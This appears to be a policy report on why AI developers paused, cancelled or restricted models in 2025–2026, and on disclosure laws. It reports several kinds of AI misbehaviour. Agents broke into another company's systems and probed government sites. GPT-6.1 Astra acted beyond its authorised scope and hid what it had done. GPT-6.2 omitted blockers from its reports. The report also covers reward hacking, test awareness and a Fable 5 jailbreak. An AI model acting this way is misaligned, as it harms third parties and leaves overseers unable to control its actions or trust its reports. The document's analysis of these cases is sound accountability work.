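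Both companies stopped some training afterwards, but they told the public at different times. OpenAI told the public in stages. In early August Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference that the company had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". On August 18 OpenAI announced it was pausing some work on its models, and Altman said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

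*Path to Astra* then reported that OpenAI had paused certain frontier training for two weeks after the breach while it isolated its training systems better, expanded its monitoring and raised its alignment thresholds. OpenAI then proceeded with smaller runs under stricter controls, but held back some larger reinforcement learning runs, meant for future versions of Astra, for longer. On August 28 it restarted the large run it had paused, and some small experiments were still waiting on September 1. An employee or auditor could check most of this against the company's computer logs. OpenAI didn't give the date the pause began or the new requirements each run had to meet.

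At about the same time, Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own, Nolan reported at the start of September. The pause had lasted several weeks and was over by then.

The late disclosure probably misled people. On August 14, Anthropic published a 186-page report saying that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards described there. Four days later OpenAI announced its own pause, and Axios wrote that the two companies were "publicly diverging" and that OpenAI had been the first to back down. But if Anthropic stopped training soon after the July incidents, its pause was still under way or had only just ended when it published the report.

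Nolan's account doesn't give the dates, so this isn't certain. The two statements are also compatible, since a company might pause until its safeguards are in place and believe that nobody needs to pause after that. But anyone following the argument in mid-August would have thought that one company had paused and the other saw no need to. Employees, journalists and legislators were debating at the time whether the whole industry should slow down, and knowing that both leading developers had already done so, at least in part, would have helped them.

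Anthropic's eventual account was otherwise fairly good. It wrote that Mythos 5 had shown "motivated reasoning" by continuing to believe it was in a simulation after finding evidence that it had reached the live internet. Both companies attributed the problem partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model can learn to get high scores in ways its trainers never intended. Anthropic listed changes such as cutting off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and adding a tool that blocks apparent escape attempts. OpenAI described a monitor that alerts staff within 30 minutes and stops the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time.

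Anthropic had once promised to stop training if its models became too powerful for it to control, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. In its revised policy, it argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections. It still paused a few months later, though no published commitment required it to pause or to tell anyone.

OpenAI paused again in September. On Friday the 25th it disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents searching federal government websites had gone beyond what they were asked to do. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that the company halted training of its latest models hours later. OpenAI disclosed this second pause almost immediately, but the incidents were weeks or months old. Transluce, an organisation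 that evaluates AI models, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website, but OpenAI did not confirm this. OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

The following Monday, September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed this the same day. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, gave the Journal an interview and sent a statement to other news organisations. OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day, and Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company could have announced the model there. It might instead have announced the cancellation there. Because the Journal published first, nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI would have volunteered the news, or when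 it had made the decision.

Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and named two ways it had done worse than the model before it. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported that these showed up in two evaluations.

The first measured whether the model stayed within its authorised scope. GPT-6.1 Astra used outside tools and services and took steps beyond its assignment without asking permission. If a user asked an assistant with this fault to draft a reply to a supplier, it might also send the reply and change the order.

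The other regression was that the model tried to hide what it had or hadn't done during a task. This makes the first regression worse, because a user who doesn't know that the assistant changed the order can't change it back.

Jain also hinted at the cause. Beaumont reported that the new version had become more persistent in completing its tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is a selling point in an agent that works for hours without supervision. But when such an agent is blocked, it has to judge whether the obstacle is a technical problem or a deliberate restriction, and the more strongly its training rewards finishing tasks, the more likely it is to try to get around the obstacle.

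This explanation clearly reaches level 3. It names two specific faults in plain language on the day the news broke, which is more than Altman said about the open-weight model and much more than Meta said about Behemoth. It also has a little of level 4, since "worse than its predecessor" is a kind of test result.

That result is hard to interpret, though, because in the reported statements Jain didn't name the two evaluations, give a score or say what score would have been good enough. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only 25 days earlier and had advertised it as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at keeping within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra also had a perfect record in the test with the traps, so a successor would do worse on a similar test whether it cheated once in a thousand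 attempts or in half of them. Jain's description fits both cases, but the first might reflect a cautious company holding to a high standard and the second an alarming failure.

OpenAI also didn't say whether the outside services that the model used without permission were real or simulated. If they were real, somebody outside OpenAI may have had a reason to hear about it, as Hugging Face did. Jain said OpenAI wanted its development to be safe both inside the company and when it ships a model to users, but the reports don't say whether employees had been using GPT-6.1 Astra for their own work or, if so, whether they stopped.

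### Delayed or scrapped?

Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, followed the New York Times and wrote that OpenAI had scrapped the release, while the Associated Press called it a delay. Gangwar used "cancels" in the headline but cautioned further down that OpenAI might still launch the model later.

Reporters disagreed about whether the release was cancelled or delayed because they had different ideas of what the product was. OpenAI had decided not to ship one particular version, and the Journal's report suggested that it would work on the safety of future models instead. That is a cancellation if each version counts as a separate product. But customers mostly think of Astra as one product that improves every month or two, so for them the next improvement was going to be late. They had expected GPT-6.1 in October, and GPT-6.2 Astra arrived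 weeks later, in mid-November.

"Cancelled" is the better word because no one ever got GPT-6.1 Astra, but it makes the decision sound more wasteful than it turned out to be. A reader who saw "scrapped" in September might reasonably have thought OpenAI had thrown away a year's work, when it may have reused most of that work seven weeks later.

### Did GPT-6.2 fix the faults?

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17. According to the summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those that imitate an agent's work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that they also took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. On the first fault, if GPT-6.1 Astra had slipped behind GPT-6 Astra at staying within its scope, GPT-6.2 Astra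 seems to have caught up.

OpenAI did not fully fix the second problem. In two tests, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work. For example, an assistant asked to summarise ten files might find one missing and hand in a summary of nine without mentioning it. This may be milder than what GPT-6.1 Astra did, since leaving something out isn't necessarily lying. But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers it under the heading "Blocker Deception", so the company evidently regards the two as related.

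OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. Like the quick patch to GPT-4o's system prompt, these instructions curb the behaviour without removing the tendency from the model's weights. Businesses that build their own products on the model would presumably have to write similar instructions themselves.

In September OpenAI cancelled a model that was worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting its own work, and in November it released another that was also worse in this respect. OpenAI may have had a good reason. The second regression could be far smaller than the first, or the cancelled model's two faults could have been dangerous mainly in combination. OpenAI may also have lowered its standard for release. The card's overview compares the released model with GPT-6 Astra, not with the cancelled model, and without GPT-6.1's scores an outsider can't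 tell which explanation is right. Publishing one score for each version would probably have settled the question.

The tests may also be getting less reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use, so its behaviour could be getting worse even if its score stays level. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reads these system cards closely, takes the level scores as a sign that OpenAI is "losing ground". His reading is harsh but hard to refute from the scores alone.

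OpenAI was in some ways franker about the model it released than about the one it cancelled. For the released model, it disclosed the omissions, the awareness of being tested, and a drop in resistance to jailbreaks that it had noticed and partly corrected. The difference is probably due more to routine than to secrecy, since OpenAI writes a system card when it launches a model, and it never launched GPT-6.1 Astra.

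### Anthropic's three decisions

Amodei's November essay has the opposite problem. He disclosed three decisions in one document, and reporters ran them together.

Anthropic paused the general release of new models because of a fault in its misuse classifiers, not in the models, so it could fix the fault without retraining anything. In the passage Johnson quoted, Amodei wrote that the pause happened "recently" and delayed some launches. He didn't name the models or say how many launches were delayed.

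Amodei did not name any fault that led to the limits on employees' use of one model, so this is the least explained of the three decisions. Limiting employees' use is not the same as postponing a release, and most companies would never mention it. But the Hugging Face breach happened during an internal test, so outsiders have good reason to care what a developer does with a model before it goes on sale.

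The postponed pretraining was the decision that made the headlines, probably because it came with a specific minimum of six weeks. To explain how the company was using the time, Amodei gave staffing figures that an auditor could check. In recent months it had moved dozens of technical staff from model-building teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it was now moving more than 100 others, as Nolan reported.

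According to Lotz, Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one caused the training delay. He was talking only about that delay, not about the limits on internal use or the paused releases. The pauses followed from a weakness that Anthropic had found.

Amodei's denial of a security incident also doesn't address the weekend's encryption rumours, which Anthropic hadn't confirmed and some experts thought overblown or mistaken. A way of defeating encryption would be a new capability, not a security incident, so his denial could be true whether or not the rumours were, and it couldn't reassure people worried about such a capability. Stronger protection for the weights would make sense in either case, and it isn't evidence for the rumours, since Anthropic had been tightening its security for months.

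The essay partly caused the reporters' confusion. Amodei wrote it to propose legislation built on five principles, and he cited Anthropic's decisions to show that the company believed in them. Earlier in the essay, he had argued that a company that visibly behaves well can push its competitors to do the same, so publicising a delay is part of Anthropic's strategy. This doesn't make the reasons false, but readers had to search an argument about legislation to find out which models were late, since when and why. Three lines giving the model, the date and the current status of each decision would have prevented most of the mistakes.

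### The cases by date

The table uses the same five levels of disclosure as before: the decision, the kind of reason, the specific fault, the test results and threshold, and what must change. Developers rarely reveal the date of a decision, so the count in the last column often starts from another event, such as a press report.

Developers published test results almost only for models that some outsiders eventually got to use. They gave no scores to explain holding back Behemoth, which no outsider had received by the end of 2025, or GPT-6.1 Astra, which no outsider had received by November 2026.

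| Date | Case | Reason the developer gave | Level of disclosure | Time to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator: delay | None (press reported prompt injection) | None at the time | Related test results at launch, later that month |
| May 2025 | Behemoth: delay | None (press reported weak progress) | None | No explanation by the end of 2025 |
| June 2025 | Open-weight model: first delay | Unexpected research result | 2 | Before the expected release |
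| July 2025 | Open-weight model: second delay | More safety tests | 2 | The week before the planned launch; test results in August |
| April 2026 | Mythos: release to partners only | Hacking ability | 3 and most of 4 | With the model's announcement |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI: first training pause | Hugging Face breach | 3 and part of 5 | Announced August 18; details September 1 |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic: training pause | Two incidents during tests | 3 and part of 5 | Early September, after the pause had ended |
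| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: delay | Possible critical hacking ability | 3 at first, then most of 4 and 5 | Reason on August 7; results 25 days later |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: second training pause | Need for additional safeguards | 2 and part of 5 | Within about two days |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra: cancellation | Exceeding its scope and misreporting its actions | 3 | Same day as the press report; decision date unknown |
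| November 2026 | Anthropic: paused general release | Misuse classifiers below standard | 3 and part of 5 | Unknown; Amodei wrote "recently" |
| November 2026 | Anthropic: limited internal use | More testing and stronger controls needed | 2 | Unknown |
| November 2026 | Anthropic: postponed pretraining | Security of weights and quality of alignment | 2 and part of 5 | During the delay |

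## What happens when a government is behind the decision?

In all of those cases, the developers made the decision themselves. In June 2026 the US government intervened twice in two weeks. It ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and then asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Officials published very little about either decision, so most of the public explanation came from companies that disagreed with the decisions.

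The interventions were also hard to reconcile with the policy the administration had just announced. On June 2 President Trump had signed an executive order calling for a voluntary system of testing new models. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that the order did not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

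### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which has the kind of hacking ability that had led the company to hold back the first Mythos in April. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for general use, so Anthropic added classifiers that block requests connected with hacking. To leave a margin for error, it set them to block many requests that were probably harmless.

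According to press reports compared in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down...* (Nolan, 2026), Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, warned senior officials about Fable 5 on Thursday. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt the model that got past its safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive barring all foreign nationals from using either model.

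The department relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries. These rules can also cover sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States, so the directive applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, and that evening it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed online.

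The controls lasted 18 days. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

### What each side said

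Anthropic explained the withdrawal within hours, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It told users what they were losing and why, and described the fault it thought officials had in mind. This is level 3 of the five disclosure levels. By contrast, Anthropic took 43 days to explain its own faults in 2025. Developers are probably more willing to explain a decision when they can blame someone else for it.

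Anthropic wrote that the directive "did not provide specific details" of the government's concern, and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. But in the same statement, Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration of the technique and read a report it believed was the basis for the directive, so it did have something in writing, though apparently not from the government.

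David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the administration's side on X that weekend. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that Dario Amodei had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. Amazon would not discuss its part, but Anthropic confirmed on June 30 that Amazon's report had led to the directive.

Anthropic's June 30 account also includes test results. In the report, Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic hadn't mentioned that code in its first statement. It now wrote that every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had still trained a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests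 more often.

| Question | Anthropic's side | The administration's side | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did officials ask before they gave the order? | The company had 90 minutes to comply and had not heard of a national security threat before, a source told Fortune | Officials spent hours asking for cooperation, and Amodei refused | None, since the calls were private |
| How serious was the jailbreak? | Minor, because weaker models can do the same things | Serious enough to justify export controls | Anthropic's results, without the material needed to repeat the tests |
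| Had a Chinese-linked group already used it? | The White House never raised this | Officials suspected it, according to Semafor | None |
| Did the government ask Amazon to test Fable 5? | No public position | It asked Amazon for feedback, an unnamed source told Politico | None |
| What would end the restriction? | Clearing up what it called a misunderstanding | A fix, according to Sacks, or stronger government defences, according to another official | The controls ended after Anthropic added the new classifier |

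Both accounts of the phone calls could be partly true. Politico reported that Amodei argued on several calls that the bypass was narrow, so the two sides evidently discussed it. But officials may have talked about a jailbreak without describing it as a threat to national security. Anthropic's June 30 account doesn't mention the calls, so it leaves open whether Amodei refused.

Anthropic has the better public evidence on how serious the jailbreak was. Its comparison shows that what Amazon got out of Fable 5 was unremarkable. It doesn't show what a more determined person could have got with the same technique, and officials may have been worrying about that. Anthropic answers that the technique worked only within the margin of probably harmless requests and exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. An outsider would need Amazon's report to check this.

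An outsider would also want to hear from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, researchers in one part of the department thought highly of the safeguards on a model that another part had just taken off the market. But the public has CAISI's opinion only from Anthropic, the company it was assessing. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out the executive order.

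The conflicting accounts of what would end the restriction mattered most to customers. Sacks said he hoped Anthropic would fix the fault so Fable 5 could return. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* noted that another official had told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Anthropic could fix a classifier in a couple of weeks, but could do little about the security of federal computers. A hospital or company deciding whether to move its work to another model had no way to tell which condition applied.

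No one had published a standard for how bad a jailbreak must be before a government acts. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since started drafting one. It would score a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's results, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. The government might disagree, but both sides would be using the same criteria.

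### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Fable 5 went offline. On June 25, The Information reported that Sam Altman had told employees in a memo that the release would be limited at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* added that two White House offices had asked for the limit, citing security. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

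OpenAI confirmed the request the next day, when it announced the model. The leak probably made little difference to what the public learned, because customers needed government clearance to use GPT-5.6 and OpenAI could hardly have launched it without explaining why. To get clearance, OpenAI shared customers' names with the government, which gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

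OpenAI objected openly but mildly. It said it didn't want this kind of process to become the "long-term default" but had agreed to it because it thought this was the best route to a wide release within weeks. Altman was blunter on X, calling the limited preview "bad news" and saying OpenAI had planned to give everyone access that day.

Nothing in OpenAI's own test results explained the restriction. OpenAI said that Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, had not reached the "critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but never produced a working one. An anonymous source told Axios that the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. That is a level 2 explanation, or perhaps level 3 on a generous reading. Readers could learn that GPT-5.6 was below OpenAI's threshold, but not whether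 the government had a threshold or what it was.

Axios reported on July 7 that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" after more testing by CAISI, and the model launched on July 9. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

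This is true in that OpenAI could legally have refused. But two weeks earlier the government had forced a competitor's models off the market, and officials said they did so because the competitor had turned down a request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the Fable directive worked as an implicit threat to the developers of every later model. The think tank has no direct evidence that OpenAI's managers considered this threat, but it would be strange if they hadn't.

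### Who owes the explanation?

If the decision was OpenAI's, as the White House says, then OpenAI owed the public an explanation. But the company hadn't wanted the restriction and could only repeat what officials had told it. When a government gets a model restricted by asking the company, then denies having restricted it, no one both knows the reasons and accepts responsibility for giving them.

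Splitting the duty to explain according to who has the information makes more sense. The developer knows which models are affected, who has lost access and what officials have told it, while the government knows why it was worried, what test it applied and what would satisfy it. A rule that applied only to developers would, at best, produce more statements like Anthropic's, which was prompt and detailed but came from one party to a dispute. Laws that require AI developers to disclose information about their models don't oblige a federal agency to explain why it restricted one. Anthropic's statement called for a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and allow judicial review whenever an administration restricts a model.

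A developer also has to be free to talk about the order, and in June both companies were, at least in practice. Anthropic announced the directive on the evening it arrived, gave the exact time, and complained about its contents. Neither company mentioned being told to keep quiet. Lutnick himself confirmed on X that the controls had been relaxed, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic's statement described the June 12 directive but did not reproduce it, so readers had to trust the company's summary.

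Future orders may be harder to discuss. If an order contains classified information, employees with security clearances could be prosecuted for publishing it. A company may also keep quiet about an order it is free to publish because it will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. A disclosure rule would therefore need a minimum that a company could always state, such as that a government has restricted the model and when it did so.

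### The framework that the White House kept private

The June 2 order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" and a voluntary framework for early access to them. Under the framework, developers could give the government up to 30 days of access to such a model before anyone else had it, and "trusted partners" could also have it early. The order did not classify the framework, but a White House official who announced its completion on August 3 wouldn't describe its contents. The Next Web reported that the official said the White House was not going to "broadcast" things to everyone merely because they were unclassified.

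The next day, officials told a handful of companies that the framework would stay private but that they would hold a public event to promote it later that month, according to Semafor. Some details came out through people briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define "state of the art". Companies had seen a draft and sent back changes, but by September they were essentially relying on memory for the final version's contents. The Hugging Face breach was caused by an unreleased model, but the framework had no process for companies to report such incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

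The Daily Signal's *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials defended the secrecy on grounds of national security and because the document was still changing. There is a reasonable case for keeping some of it private. A developer that knew the exact benchmark could train a model to score just below the threshold. Spies could learn from a list of trusted partners which companies had a powerful model early and were worth breaking into. Developers also want some secrecy because they are handing over unreleased products, and the order directs agencies to protect their intellectual property.

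The government also needs to be able to act quickly. Jassy's warning reached officials on a Thursday, and the directive went out the next day. If a hostile group had been using the jailbreak, a public hearing would have come too late. But urgency only justifies delaying the explanation. By July Anthropic had blocked the technique and published its own account, and it is hard to see what emergency still prevented the government from publishing one too.

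None of this explains why the procedure itself has to be secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Secrecy could also weaken a voluntary scheme. Semafor reported that people in the industry worried that companies outside the briefings wouldn't take part because they knew too little about it.

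Critics of the framework include the libertarian Cato Institute (2026), which objects that it violates the rule of law, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Their main complaint is that a company can't tell what standard its model has to meet and can't appeal if officials hold the model back. In the Center's hypothetical example, an administration secretly gives one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuses the other party.

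The critics also suspect retaliation against Anthropic. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it sought limits on their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon later declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quoted Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who couldn't tell whether the directive was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

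The GPT-5.6 request is some evidence for Sacks, since it suggests officials worried about any model this capable, whoever made it. But officials sent OpenAI a request and Anthropic an order. If they had first asked Amodei and he had refused, they treated the two companies much the same, but if they hadn't asked, they were far harsher with the company they were already fighting. So the suspicion of retaliation depends heavily on what happened in a few private phone calls. A published procedure with a written request and reply would have settled the matter. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have taken similar action against Mythos.

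### The lawsuit over the records

On August 7 the nonprofit Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, to ask four agencies for the framework. It sued them on September 1. The group wrote in its *Complaint* (2026) that it was seeking only the framework's text, participants, terms of participation and criteria for access, not the classified benchmarks. It contrasted the government's silence with OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach, a 37-page technical report published within about six weeks.

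The government responded to the suit quickly but released little information. In mid-September it handed over 132 pages. These revealed the framework "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

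The government did have to list the records it was withholding. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated July 31. As the legal authority for the programme, the government cited a draft executive order from May 24, nine days before Trump signed the final version. The other 28 records are messages sent to AI companies between June 25 and September 17, naming the trusted partners cleared to use a model before its release. The messages show that officials were clearing individual customers both before and after the White House said in July that it neither required nor granted permission for releases.

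The government withheld the framework partly under a FOIA exemption for national security, writing that disclosure could cause "grave damage". That exemption applies only to properly classified information, but an official had referred to the framework as unclassified in August. The government may have classified it since then, or it may be relying on an exemption that doesn't apply. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the question by November 6.

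## What must developers already disclose about AI models?

What an AI developer must disclose depends mainly on three state laws, the European Union's AI Act and the developer's own published policies. None of these laws requires a developer to tell the public why it held a model back, but they make large developers report in confidence on some models they have never released. The Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies, so nobody can use it to ask OpenAI why it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

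### Who the state laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first and has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Wilson Sonsini describes as largely modelled on the other two. Most of it also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the rules on safety frameworks and audits start a year later.

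All three laws apply to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning done after the original training run. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large", and has more duties, if it and its affiliates together made over $500 million in revenue the year before.

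The computing threshold may exclude models that almost anyone would call frontier models. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If Anthropic counts operations the way SB 53 does, it doesn't have to publish risk summaries for those models or report incidents involving them. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but California passed the law partly to avoid relying on developers to volunteer this information. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the law's definition of a frontier model.

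### What the public gets, and when

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Smaller developers need to include only basic information such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

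The California Legislature defined "catastrophic" narrowly. The model must be able to contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage. It must also do so in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Flattery and bad medical advice are well outside this definition. Even for catastrophic risks, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

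To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model doesn't count, and neither does use by the developer's own staff. Anthropic's April release of Mythos to only its Glasswing partners would probably count, since the partners used the model to find flaws in their own systems. So the laws can apply to a model that the public can't use.

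A delay therefore only postpones the report. If GPT-6 Astra was above the threshold, OpenAI had to summarise its catastrophic-risk tests by the time it launched the model, but it didn't have to mention that those tests had caused a delay. If a developer cancels a model, it never has to publish the report. The next version's transparency report doesn't have to compare it with the cancelled model, the comparison that readers of the GPT-6.2 system card most needed.

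Large developers must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. If they make a material change to the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Suppose a company's framework requires a model to refuse 95% of dangerous requests, and its new model refuses 90%. The company would have to explain the change publicly if it lowered the requirement to 90% and released the model, but it wouldn't have to explain anything if it kept the requirement and canceled the model.

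This makes some sense, because the public has more to fear from the release. But the law therefore produces a record of when a company relaxed its rules, and no record of when it followed them to its own disadvantage. Anyone who wants to know whether a framework ever stops a release has to rely on announcements and leaks.

All three laws limit what a company can say if it chooses to explain a delay. They forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a frontier model, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a company cancels a model because it gives real help with biological weapons, then tells reporters that its safety tests found nothing serious. If the company is a large developer, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The company would not have violated this rule by saying nothing.

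### What developers report in confidence

Frontier developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The three laws define these in almost the same words. An incident counts if:

- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury; or
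- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these covers a near miss.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred |
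| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Can the public request the report? | No | No | No |
| First annual report with anonymised totals | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

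If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Like SB 53, the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* exempt incident reports from state public records laws. California's legislators wrote that information in these reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a fair reason to withhold some of the contents, but the exemption covers the whole report, including the date and the company's name.

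The Hugging Face breach was the first big test of the definition. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the breach didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a report. There were no reports of injuries, and the damage was presumably far below a billion dollars, so only the item about deception could have applied. But that item concerns a model that deceives its own developer, and the main victim here was another company. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom had made a mistake in vetoing Wiener's earlier, broader bill.

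New York's original definition of an incident might have worked better. The first version of the RAISE Act counted an event as an incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", whether or not the harm had happened (Willkie, 2025). This covered events such as the escape of a model's weights and a critical failure of technical controls, according to National Law Review. Models that break out of a test environment and into another company's systems are a decent example of failed controls. The amendments replaced this definition with California's. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

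The other confidential duty matters more for models that are never released. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. This applies even if no incident has occurred and whether or not the model will ever be released. The public can't request these summaries either.

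Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal that accepts confidential reports from developers and the public. A company in Hugging Face's position could therefore tell the state about an attack even if the developer had no duty to. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers inside the company, but it doesn't cover reports to journalists. This gap is significant because the public first learned about the problems with Operator, Behemoth and GPT-6.1 Astra from press reports.

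### The European Union

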